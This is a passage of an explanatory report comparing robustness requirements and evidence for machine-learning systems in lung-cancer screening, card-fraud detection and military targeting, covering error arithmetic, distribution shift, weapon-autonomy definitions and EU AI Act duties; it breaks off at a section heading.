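# Robustness requirements and safeguards for machine learning in lung-cancer diagnosis, card-fraud detection and military targeting

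## What do these three systems do, and how can they go wrong?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers give a program many past cases with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs match those answers reasonably well. The finished program, or model, then processes new cases. Hospitals use such models to look for lung cancer on chest scans. Banks use them to stop payments with stolen cards, and armed forces use them to pick out possible targets from more footage and intelligence than their analysts could review.

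In all three systems, a model turns data about a case into a score, and a person or another piece of software acts if the score is high enough. The main differences are in what happens next. After a false alarm, a patient usually gets another scan, a shopper has to find another way to pay, and a building may be hit by a missile. A bank can correct its mistake with a phone call, but a strike can't be undone. Radiologists have days or weeks to look again at a suspicious spot, while a bank has to approve or decline a payment in under a second. A cardholder will probably notice a fraudulent charge within weeks, but a missed cancer may take a year or more to become apparent, and in war the facts may never be known.

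### One case through each system

Lung screening programmes offer low-dose CT, a stack of X-ray slices through the chest, to people at high risk, mostly long-term smokers. A radiologist checks the scan for nodules, small spots of denser tissue, most of which are harmless. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared one program that helps with this, eyonis LCS, in February 2026. According to the FDA record in Innolitics' *Median LCS (internal name) / eyonis LCS (trade name) (1.0)*, the software marks nodules as probably benign, suspicious or very suspicious. It gives each one a malignancy score, along with the rate of cancer at that score in a reference population. It also reports each nodule's slice number, diameters and volume, with snapshots, but according to the record, none of this can replace a medical expert's judgment. The radiologist accepts or rejects the marks, adds anything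 the software missed, and writes a report that might recommend a routine scan next year, an earlier one, or a biopsy.

Radiologists can read the scan alone and then check the software's marks (second reader), or have the marks on screen from the start (concurrent reader, which is how eyonis LCS works). *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review that pooled earlier studies, reports that radiologists found more nodules with the software's help in both modes. False positives per scan also rose in four of the five studies that counted them. The software can also read first, so that radiologists open only the scans it flags. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* describes a simulation in which this cut the average reading time from 164 seconds to 143, but if the software misses a cancer, no radiologist looks at that scan.

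Suppose a customer taps a card to buy shoes. The shop's bank sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card. A fraud model compares the payment's amount, shop, place and time with the issuing bank's records, including how this customer usually spends, and produces a score within a fraction of a second. If the score is low, the bank approves the payment. If it is middling, the bank may challenge the customer by asking for a one-time code or a confirmation in its app. If it is high, the bank declines the payment. Normally no employee sees the payment before the bank replies to the shop. Employees get involved later, when a customer calls to complain or an analyst reviews a queue of suspicious accounts. A genuine payment that the bank refuses as suspected fraud is a false decline. When the bank approves a fraudulent payment, it may not learn of the fraud until the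 cardholder reads a statement. The wait between the model's score and finding out whether the payment was fraudulent is the label delay.

Military targeting starts with satellite pictures, drone video, radar tracks, intercepted messages and human reports. A model picks out objects that resemble the launchers or vehicles in its training examples. Analysts or other software combine each detection with any intelligence on file about that place. The result is a nominated target, with a location, a description and a reason for thinking it is military. An officer with the authority to approve strikes then reviews the nomination and considers the likely harm to civilians. If the officer approves, commanders assign a weapon, and a crew fires it. Afterwards, analysts try to work out what the weapon hit, often from overhead pictures.

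The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under development, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten that a congressional watchdog examined include tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. The human approver's role may also be changing. The Pentagon quietly revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. The revision came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The new text describes humans as initiating actions in current practice, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does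 not select or strike targets on its own.

### How people measure these systems

Sensitivity is the share of true cases (cancers, frauds or military objects) that a system flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. In the maker's tests, eyonis LCS had a sensitivity of 93.3%, meaning it found about 93 of every 100 people with lung cancer (GO2, *FDA Clears eyonis LCS for Use in Lung Cancer Screening*, 2026). Its specificity was 92.4%, so it raised a false alarm for roughly 8 of every 100 people without the disease.

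Both numbers depend on the decision threshold, the score above which the system flags, declines or nominates. With a lower threshold, the system catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a sensitivity figure alone, since a program that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* gives ranges for nodule detection that show the trade-off, with 86–98% sensitivity for AI models against 68–76% for radiologists, but 78–87% specificity against 87–92%. The AI models' higher sensitivity may come partly from a better ability to recognise nodules and partly from a lower threshold.

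Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. It's the number that matters most to whoever acts on an alarm, and it depends heavily on how common true cases are.

A model is well calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about one in ten of the cases it scores at 10% is real. A model can rank cases perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose the software tells a radiologist that, in the reference population, 5% of all nodules and 10% of those with a certain score were malignant. In a clinic where only 1% of nodules are malignant, the same score would mean a risk of about 2%, assuming that nothing else differs between the two groups. A radiologist who used the 10% figure there would overestimate the risk about fivefold.

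Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when conditions differ from those in its training, whether by chance or because someone deliberately changed them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), which set US policy on military and intelligence AI, defines it similarly and explicitly includes performance "outside intended operating conditions". The memorandum separates this from reliability, which means performing as required under given conditions. A system can easily have one without the other. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes racing drones, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers altered the track slightly, the human pilots won easily.

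### Why most alarms can be false even when the system is good

Cancers, frauds and military objects are rare among the things these systems examine. The share of true cases among everything examined is called the base rate. When it is low, even a small error rate on the many harmless cases can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. The table gives worked examples using illustrative inputs, not measurements of any particular product.

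| | Chest scans | Card payments | Objects under surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases examined | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| True cases | 100 cancers (1%) | 1,000 frauds (0.1%) | 100 military (1%) |
| Sensitivity | 73% | 80% | 95% |
| Specificity | 91% | 99.5% | 99% |
| True cases flagged | 73 | 800 | 95 |
| True cases missed | 27 | 200 | 5 |
| False alarms | 891 | 4,995 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 7.6% | 13.8% | 49% |

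Take the scans. Of 10,000 people, 100 have cancer and the system finds 73 of them. The other 9,900 don't, and the system wrongly flags 9% of those, which is 891 people. That makes 964 alarms, of which 73 are real. As a formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The calculation is easier to do in one's head with odds. The odds after an alarm are the odds before it multiplied by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. For the scans, 0.73 ÷ 0.09 is about 8, so an alarm raises the odds of cancer from 1:99 to about 8:99. The multiplier for the military objects is far better, at 95, but it still only brings the odds to about even.

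The 1% base rate for cancer is about right for a first round of screening. *Artificial intelligence in a Brazilian lung cancer screening program* reports nine cancers among 790 people, or 1.1%. The 73% and 91% fall inside the ranges for radiologists given above, though those ranges are for spotting nodules, not cancers. Even with the better eyonis LCS test figures and the same 1% base rate, the software would find 93 cancers and raise about 750 false alarms, so only 11% of alarms would be real. The payment and military figures are round numbers chosen for the arithmetic.

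The Brazilian work also shows how much a positive predictive value depends on what counts as a "true case". The AI software flagged 272 of 779 scans, and radiologists reading the same scans also called half of the flagged ones positive. Those readings counted as the true cases, so the software's positive predictive value was 50%, far above 7.6%. The whole programme found only nine cancers, so at most about 3% of the flagged scans can have belonged to people with cancer.

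A system can be useful even if few of its alarms are real. In the scan example, the software flags fewer than a tenth of the people, and that group includes nearly three quarters of the cancers. Whether 891 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the people wrongly flagged. In the payment example, if the bank declines every payment the model flags, a customer who makes 500 genuine payments a year can expect two or three refusals. If the bank raised its threshold and then caught 70% of fraud and flagged 0.25% of genuine payments (again, invented numbers), it would miss 100 more frauds but wrongly decline about 2,500 fewer payments.

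For targeting, the worry is that the 49% can fall quickly. If the same software is moved from a front line to a city where 0.1% of the objects it examines are military, fewer than 9% of the objects it nominates will be military, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A test report from the front line would not show this drop.

### Where the failures come from

So far the arithmetic has assumed that sensitivity and specificity hold steady. Often they don't.

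One common reason is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it meets in use. In lung scans, the difference can be slice thickness. Developers often work with selected thin-slice scans, while many hospitals routinely produce thicker ones. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* describes an evaluation of two commercial systems on 102 routine scans with 5-millimetre slices, containing 353 nodules or masses. The systems found 80–89% of them, while radiologists found 90–94%. The systems also raised roughly five to eight false alarms per scan, compared with two to four for radiologists. Software usually has higher sensitivity than radiologists, but here it had lower. Because the evaluation compared software with radiologists, it doesn't measure how much worse the same software would perform on thick slices than on thin ones,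 but it is a good reason not to assume that results carry over.

A model can also fit conditions at launch but become less accurate later because people change their behaviour, as happens in card fraud. Suppose a bank trains a model on last year's payments. By summer, its customers have adopted a new way of paying, which the model flags as suspicious only because it was rare last year. Meanwhile, criminals have abandoned the patterns the bank learned to block. False declines and missed frauds gradually increase, even though the code has no fault. This is also distribution shift, but it needs a different remedy because a test before launch can't detect a change that hasn't happened yet.

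These systems can also go wrong because their input data is stale or wrong, even when the model works perfectly. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, and it's unclear whether the swarm may seek out individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it. Recognising tanks more accurately would not settle that question. Old addresses, mislabelled buildings and scans filed under the wrong patient's name cause similar problems.

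The last source is deliberate manipulation, where somebody arranges the system's input to make it give a wrong answer. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs autonomy in US weapons, includes jamming, spoofing and decoys in its definition of "failure", alongside ordinary malfunctions and coding errors. The simplest example is a dummy vehicle. Fraudsters have the same incentive to make a theft look like shopping. Lung screening rarely faces this problem, because hardly anybody gains from hiding a tumour. Manipulation also makes performance measures less reliable. A specificity of 99% is an average over the objects in a test, but an enemy who controls which objects reach the sensor can choose ones the system is more likely to misclassify.

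### From decision support to autonomous weapons

The damage from a wrong target nomination depends partly on whether a person has to act on it before a weapon fires. US policy classifies weapons on this basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the official categories to the popular phrases "human in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop".

A decision-support system nominates or ranks targets for people to approve, but does not fire weapons itself. The targeting software in the walk-through above is a decision-support system.

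Once activated, a semi-autonomous weapon system (human in the loop) should engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than every tank of a given model. The system may do much of the rest by itself, including tracking targets, timing the shot and homing in. Many "fire and forget" missiles are semi-autonomous in this sense.

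An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Department of Defense includes operator-supervised weapons in this category. These "human on the loop" weapons are designed so that an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Autonomous weapons without such supervision are called "human out of the loop" weapons.

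The same machine can fit the US definitions of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, because the first depends on what a weapon *can* do and the second on what its users *intend* it to do. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call on each target. In effect, the military is using a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one, and a change of procedure could make it autonomous in use with no change to the hardware. The capability isn't new. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys radar emitters, arguably meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon.

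The directive's wording may soon change, because in June 2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the January 2023 version remains the reference.

The Pentagon is not publicly known to be using large general-purpose models, the kind behind today's chatbots, inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They are more likely to be used for planning and decision support, which the directive mostly doesn't cover because it excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The directive therefore covers software inside a weapon that ranks targets for an operator, but it may not cover a separate program that ranks the same targets for the same operator, who then orders a strike with some other weapon.

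## How strict should the requirements be for each system?

The system whose errors do the most harm should face the strictest requirements, but strictness should also depend on whether anyone can undo the damage, how long people have to check the output, who suffers from the error and whether somebody is trying to cause it.

| | Lung screening | Card payments | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a false alarm | Worry, extra scans, occasionally a needless biopsy | A refused purchase | Civilian deaths |
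| Harm from a miss | Late treatment, sometimes too late | Stolen money | An enemy weapon that stays in use |
| Can anyone undo it? | A false alarm mostly, a missed cancer often not | Nearly always | No |
| Time to check | Days or weeks | Under a second | Seconds to months |
| Who bears a false alarm | The patient | The customer and the shop | People at or near the target |
| Who bears a miss | The patient | Usually the bank or the shop | The attacker's own side |
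| Adversary | Hardly ever | Always | Always |

How rare errors need to be depends largely on how much harm they do. Whether that harm can be reversed determines how much evidence is needed before the system is used. A bank can try a new model on a small share of payments and compensate the customers it wrongly refuses, so much of its evidence can come from use. An army can't try out strikes that way, so it needs its evidence beforehand.

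People also tend to guard best against errors that harm them. A bank that refunds stolen money sees the loss from every missed fraud in its accounts, but the only sign of a false decline may be that the customer starts using another card. In targeting, the side that sets the threshold suffers if the system misses an enemy launcher, but other people suffer if it mistakes a delivery truck for one. This is a good reason for someone other than the operator to set the requirements.

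On these grounds, targeting needs the strictest requirements and card fraud the lightest. But the small harms from wrongly refused payments add up. At the false-alarm rate in the earlier payment example, a bank handling 100 million payments would refuse about half a million genuine ones. The ranking also applies only to particular uses of the software. The same lung program needs much stronger evidence as a first reader, when no radiologist opens the scans it clears, than as a second reader.

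### How safety engineers approach the problem

Engineers faced this question with aircraft and chemical plants long before machine learning. They start with a hazard analysis, a list of what could go wrong, what would cause it and what harm would follow. They then estimate how likely each hazard is, choose safeguards and write requirements that can be tested. For a targeting system, one hazard would be nominating a school as a target, and possible causes include recognition errors, old maps and mislabelled buildings.

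Kush Varshney and Homa Alemzadeh, in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), applied four established engineering strategies to learned models:

- **Inherently safe design** removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as when airship builders replaced hydrogen with helium. For machine learning, Varshney and Alemzadeh suggested models that people can inspect, so that developers can strip out inputs with no causal link to the answer.
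- **Safety margins** allow for conditions worse than expected. A bridge carries more than its rated load, and developers can likewise train a model for the worst plausible conditions instead of average ones.
- **Safe failure** means that a system does no harm when it stops working. A model can decline to answer when it is unsure.
- **Procedural safeguards** are measures such as training, warnings and audits. Varshney and Alemzadeh also included open data and open code, which let outsiders find flaws.

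Lung screening can use all four fairly easily. If radiologists read every scan anyway, the design removes the hazard of a scan that nobody checks for cancer. Safe failure is harder for a bank, which has to approve or decline the payment even if the model returns no score. If a targeting system fails by nominating no targets, civilians are usually safe, but soldiers under fire may not be.

The 2025 report by the National Academies updates this engineering approach. Its committee assumes that learned components will never be perfect, so the system around them has to compensate for their errors. The best image classifier it cites labels 97% of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. A common target for safety-critical systems is an error rate of one in a billion, which is 30 million times lower than that classifier's. The committee concludes that existing machine-learning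 methods can't close this gap alone.

ImageNet error rates and safety targets are only loosely comparable, because the first measure wrong labels, many of which would do no harm, while the second limit failures of a whole system. One in a billion would also be an odd target for lung software when radiologists miss about a quarter of nodules. For that software, it is more useful to compare patients' results with and without it. Still, comparing ImageNet scores with safety targets shows that a score which would win a machine-learning competition can be far from good enough for a component that nothing else checks.

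The committee considered only physical harm, with cars, robots and power grids as its main examples, so card fraud is outside its scope. The textbook chapter *Safety* argues that developers of less dangerous software are wrong to ignore safety engineering, since their products can still cause stress and other smaller harms. Hazard analysis seems just as useful to a bank, even if the worst hazard is a customer stranded without money.

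### Why a good accuracy score is not enough

Training usually minimises the average error, so a model can do well overall while doing badly on rare cases. If 1% of the buildings in a test are schools, a model that gets every school wrong and everything else right scores 99%. In Frueh's *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), committee member Thomas Dietterich says that machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

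A model can also get the right answers for the wrong reasons. The National Academies committee describes one that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. Test pictures from the same source as the training pictures would also show bears in snow, so the test would not expose the problem. Similarly, a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may do worse at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients.

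New kinds of object are harder still. Developers can hold back some types of vehicle during training and then check whether the system recognises them as unfamiliar. This works only if those vehicles are representative of the new objects the system will meet, which nobody can check before deployment. Systems are also vulnerable to deliberate attacks. On RobustBench, a public test with manipulated images, researchers had not got accuracy much above 70%.

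Mathematical proof would be an attractive alternative to testing, but it is still far behind the models in use. Proof methods can handle small networks and narrow disturbances, such as tiny changes to pixels. A change in the weather is not a narrow disturbance, as the National Academies committee points out, and neither is a new scanner. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on tests, and need better ones.

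The report gives findings and research gaps rather than formal recommendations, but it describes in some detail what better tests would involve. Developers would divide the conditions of use into a catalogue of scenarios and set lower error limits where mistakes do more harm. For lung software, the catalogue might include thick-slice scans and scarred lungs. Each component would report calibrated uncertainty and detect unfamiliar inputs, and the system as a whole would detect when it had left the conditions it was built for. A separate team would collect its own test data and alter backgrounds to expose shortcuts like the snow.

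The National Academies committee also thinks manufacturers should have to show that a system is sufficiently safe before broad use, whereas regulators often investigate after an accident. Operators would report accidents and near misses to an independent body. The committee is uneasy about current medical practice, where imaging software advises a doctor who remains responsible for the patient, because engineers in safety-critical fields generally expect a system to be safe without relying on a person to step in.

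The committee admits that methods for evaluating whole systems in their real setting barely exist, so a regulator who demanded evidence from such evaluations today might be asking for something nobody yet knows how to produce.

### Setting the threshold from the costs of errors

Once a model gives calibrated probabilities, somebody has to decide how high a probability justifies action. For card payments, simple arithmetic gives an answer.

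Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent. If the bank declines it, there is a 1 − *p* chance that the payment was genuine, at a cost of C_FP (the cost of a false positive, here a false decline). If the bank approves it, there is a *p* chance that it was fraudulent, at a cost of C_FN (the cost of a false negative, here a missed fraud). Declining is cheaper on average when

(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

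which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

If a bank loses the full amount when it approves a fraudulent $100 payment and $5 when it declines a genuine one, it should decline when the risk of fraud is above 5 ÷ 105, or 4.8%. At a 10% risk, approving costs $10 on average and declining costs $4.50, so the bank should decline even though the payment is 90% likely to be genuine. With the same $5 cost, the threshold is 20% for a $20 payment and 0.5% for a $1,000 payment.

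Choosing the right threshold and applying it correctly require accurate cost estimates and well-calibrated fraud scores. If some refused customers leave for good and the true cost of a false decline is $25, the threshold for the $100 payment rises from 4.8% to 20%. A bank that leaves out its customers' costs will decline too many payments. If the model gives a score of 6% to payments of which only 3% are fraudulent, the bank will decline them at an average cost of $4.85, when approving them would have cost $3.

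A bank that can easily check a payment can use a less precise model. Suppose that a one-time code stops every fraudster, lets every genuine customer through, and causes delay and annoyance equivalent to a 50-cent loss. For the $100 payment, asking for the code is then the best choice at any risk between 0.5% and 90%, so the bank no longer needs a model that can separate a 4% risk from a 6% risk. Real codes are less reliable, but the example shows why having time to check matters so much.

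The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how much worse one error is being treated than the other. A clinic that follows up every nodule with at least a 5% chance of cancer is implicitly treating a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a needless follow-up. Making that ratio explicit lets doctors and patients discuss it, though they may disagree with it.

### Why the cost rule does not carry over to targeting

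Suppose a military planner thinks missing a missile launcher is nine times as bad as hitting a house. The formula gives a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, so the planner would strike buildings that are up to 90% likely to be houses.

Under the law of armed conflict, a target's value does not justify accepting more doubt about whether it is military. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires attackers to consider a person a civilian if there is doubt (Article 50(1)). If there is doubt about how a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is being used, they must presume that it is not in military use (Article 52(3)). Attackers weigh military advantage against civilian harm in a separate test, after they have established that the target is military.

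How much doubt triggers the presumption is less clear, because neither article gives a percentage. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that it understood Article 50(1) to apply only when "substantial" doubt remains after an assessment. The United States has never ratified the protocol, though a 2023 revision of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual added a similar presumption. The exact standard is therefore debatable, but it can't depend on the target's value.

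The formula also faces a moral objection. A bank that refuses a genuine payment can compensate the customer, so it makes some sense to put both errors on one scale, but destroying launchers elsewhere does not compensate the residents of a house struck by mistake. The formula can still help with a smaller decision, such as which sites analysts should examine first, because a false alarm there only wastes time.

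### How many successful trials are enough?

A buyer may want evidence that a system fails dangerously less than once in 1,000 uses. The amount of testing this requires is simple to calculate if the test produces no failures.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, we look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

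(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a failure rate below one in 1,000, a system needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. To support a rate below one in a billion, it needs about three billion. If a system fails once in 3,000 trials, the result supports only a rate below about one in 630.

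Relevant trials can be much scarcer than they seem. To show that lung software almost never misses a certain kind of large, obvious tumour, developers need 3,000 scans with such tumours. If even 1% of people screened had one, developers would have to screen 300,000 people. To show that a targeting system nominates fewer than one school in 1,000, testers need 3,000 different schools. Video frames of the same school don't count as separate trials because they aren't independent.

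The rule's most important assumption is that the trials resemble actual use. Distribution shift can make that assumption false in a hospital or a bank, and in war the enemy has a strong incentive to make it false. For targeting, the rule therefore sets a minimum amount of testing, but passing those tests does not establish the failure rate in combat.

### What European law requires

The legal duties in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers most kinds of AI, do not follow the stakes. Targeting has the highest stakes of the three uses, but the Act exempts AI used only for military purposes.

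The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. One route into that class is through product law. It covers AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an independent assessment before sale, as diagnostic software generally does. Three of the duties matter most here:

- **Article 9** requires a risk management process for the system's whole life, including tests against metrics and thresholds that the developer has set in advance.
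- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.
- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resilience to faults and manipulation.

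None of these articles sets a maximum error rate.

The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. It includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness but exempts software that detects financial fraud, so a bank's loan model may be high-risk while its card-fraud model is not. Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act's preamble justifies this partly by calling international law the more appropriate framework for lethal force. Other rules apply to fraud detection and military targeting, including US guidance on bank models and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but the Act adds high-risk duties only for the lung-cancer software.

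Even those duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. A lung-cancer diagnosis program already on the market could therefore remain exempt for years.

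The duties may also shrink before they apply. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where only a few of the Act's provisions would still cover them, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The July regulation moved machinery but left medical devices where they were. It also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, so that the overlapping AI duties can be limited. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's public health committee backed removing duplicate requirements and asked for AI rules tailored to medical devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, but this negotiating position is not yet law.

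### The case for asking less

Strict requirements can also do harm by delaying systems that would improve on current practice. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 people screened each year have cancer, and that radiologists find 73 of those cancers without software and would find 80 with it (invented figures). Each year of delay would then leave seven more cancers undetected. A bank that spends six months testing a better fraud model loses money to thieves that the model could have saved. If a new targeting tool really did distinguish homes from weapons depots better than analysts can, delaying it would lead to civilian deaths that it could have prevented.

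Industry objects more narrowly to duplication. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that makers of cancer-detection software must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety under device law, and that a separate AI assessment would repeat this work without adding a meaningful check. MedTech Dive reports that the Commission expects its whole revision of device law to save about €3.3 billion a year, though that figure covers far more than AI.

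The campaign group Health Action International replied in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices moved out of the Act's main regime would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful duties that go with it. It also argued that copying the requirements into device law would not close the gap. The two sides disagree mostly about whether device law covers AI-specific problems such as poor robustness. If it does, a second assessment wastes money. MedTech Europe's argument gives no reason to require less evidence overall, because it depends on device law already being strict.

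The argument from delay is stronger, but it holds only if the program performs as well in ordinary clinics as it did in its maker's tests. The requirement is meant to check this. Without that performance, clinics can't count on detecting the seven extra cancers, and if the program leads radiologists to miss more cancers, adopting it early will cause deaths.

Developers can reduce the harm from delay by running a new system silently, recording its output without acting on it. A hospital can compare the software's marks with its radiologists' reports and later diagnoses, and a bank can score live payments while its old model makes the decisions. Neither has to expose anyone to the new system's mistakes. Silent running reveals less about a targeting system, because analysts may never learn whether a building that nobody struck was a weapons depot.

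## What should a lung-cancer system have to show before it reads patients' scans?

A developer can test lung-cancer software on stored scans in an afternoon, while a trial that counts deaths takes years. The slower kinds of evidence provide information that the quicker ones can't, so they form a rough hierarchy.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out scans | The model learned more than its training examples | Whether it works on another hospital's scans |
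| External validation | Accuracy carries over to other hospitals, scanners, doses and patient groups | Which nodules the average hides |
| Stress tests | The nodule types, sizes and scan settings that cause misses | How often those come up, and whether the misses matter |
| Reader studies | Whether radiologists find more with the software's help | What they do with real patients and a full worklist |
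| Prospective trials | Changes in findings, follow-up scans and waiting times in real care | Whether patients live longer, unless the trial is huge |
| Patient outcomes | Fewer deaths, late cancers or needless operations | Whether the next version does as well |

Most products on sale have only part of the evidence they need. Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, looked for peer-reviewed studies published before 2025 on 16 programs with the CE mark, which allows sale in Europe. They found none for six programs and 60 for the other ten. Forty-two of these studies measured the software's accuracy, and 15 measured its effect on radiologists' judgments. One dealt with decisions about care, and none with whether patients did better. Only four studies tested the software prospectively, on patients as they arrived.

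The six makers may well have shown unpublished data to a regulator. A hospital choosing between products can't read that data, though.

### Accuracy on stored scans

Developers normally set some scans aside before training and test the finished model on those. A good score shows the model has learned something general about nodules. But the held-out scans usually come from the same hospitals and machines as the training scans, so testing on them can't reveal shortcuts like recognizing bears by the snow behind them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) cites a 2022 review in which 70 of 86 radiology algorithms did worse on outside data, and about a quarter of the 86 did much worse.

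External validation uses scans from places that supplied no training data. Peeters, Obreja and colleagues, in *Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation*, gave research teams about 4,000 American screening scans for training, then tested the teams' systems on nodules from three European screening trials. The systems had to separate malignant from benign nodules of 5 to 15 millimetres. The best one had an AUC of 0.78, against an average of 0.70 for 65 radiologists. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless nodule. Guessing gives 0.5.)

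A model trained on one continent can beat radiologists on scans from another. Its margin over them is probably slightly inflated, because the competition's organisers picked the winner by its score on the European nodules and then compared it with radiologists on some of the same nodules. A competition entry's success is also weak evidence of how any particular product would perform.

The most useful comparison of products so far concerns chest X-rays. Hall (2026), in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software*, reports that Ahmed Maiter and colleagues in Sheffield ran seven CE-marked programs on images from the same 5,235 patients, 72 of whom had a visible lung cancer. The least sensitive program found 15 of the 72 cancers (20.8%), and the most sensitive found 56 (77.8%). Compared with the radiologists' reports, one program added 10 false positives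 and another added 2,039. All the images came from one hospital's X-ray system, so the programs might rank differently elsewhere, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide spread.

### Stress tests

Stress tests check which kinds of scan or nodule the software handles badly, by changing one condition at a time or by counting misses separately for each type of nodule.

Soliman did the first of these with 21 public scans and a freely available model. Adding noise to imitate a half or a quarter of the radiation dose lowered sensitivity only from 45% to about 42%. Averaging neighbouring slices to imitate 5-millimetre ones cut it to 26%. Random noise leaves a nodule's shape mostly intact, but a thick slice blends a small nodule with the air above and below it, making it fainter.

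The absolute figures are not very trustworthy. Soliman treats the scans as external, but the model's training set came from the same public collection, so 45% is surprisingly low and suggests a fault in the setup. The comparison between versions of the same scans is more believable, and any hospital could easily repeat it.

Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues (2026) took the other approach in *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*. Besides running the evaluation of 102 thick-slice scans described earlier, they worked out which lesions each reader tended to miss. One program was weak near the centre of the chest. The other did worse in patients with ten or more nodules and, more worryingly, on masses of 3 centimetres or more, which are the easiest for a person to see. It probably did worse on masses because developers train nodule detectors on nodules,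 which are by definition smaller than 3 centimetres. One of the two radiologists had trouble with different lesions, especially faint "ground-glass" ones. These differences are a decent argument for pairing software with a radiologist, but six patients supplied 138 of the 353 lesions, so the patterns could differ in another group.

Software also has trouble with ground-glass nodules, hazy patches that can be an early form of lung cancer. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a Critical Blind Spot*, tested two commercial programs on 150 nodules, one per patient, and the programs missed 19 and 22 of them. In the main group of 100 patients, ground-glass nodules made up 12 of one program's 13 misses and 11 of the other's 14. Liang and colleagues put the blind spot at a density of about −730 on the Hounsfield scale, where air is −1,000 and water is 0. That number is less certain than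 the general finding because they measured the density of only the missed nodules. Without the density of the detected ones, nobody can say where detection starts to fail. One program's version number also suggests that it dates from 2019.

The pass mark for detecting ground-glass nodules should depend on their size. Liang and colleagues point out that many nodules of 5 millimetres or less hardly grow, and that following up all of them would lead to needless surgery.

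Buyers can find some gaps in what a program detects without testing it. None of the 16 programs that Antonissen and colleagues examined detects nodules inside the airways or cancers associated with cysts, and only two list nodules touching the lung's lining among those they detect.

### What radiologists do with the software's help

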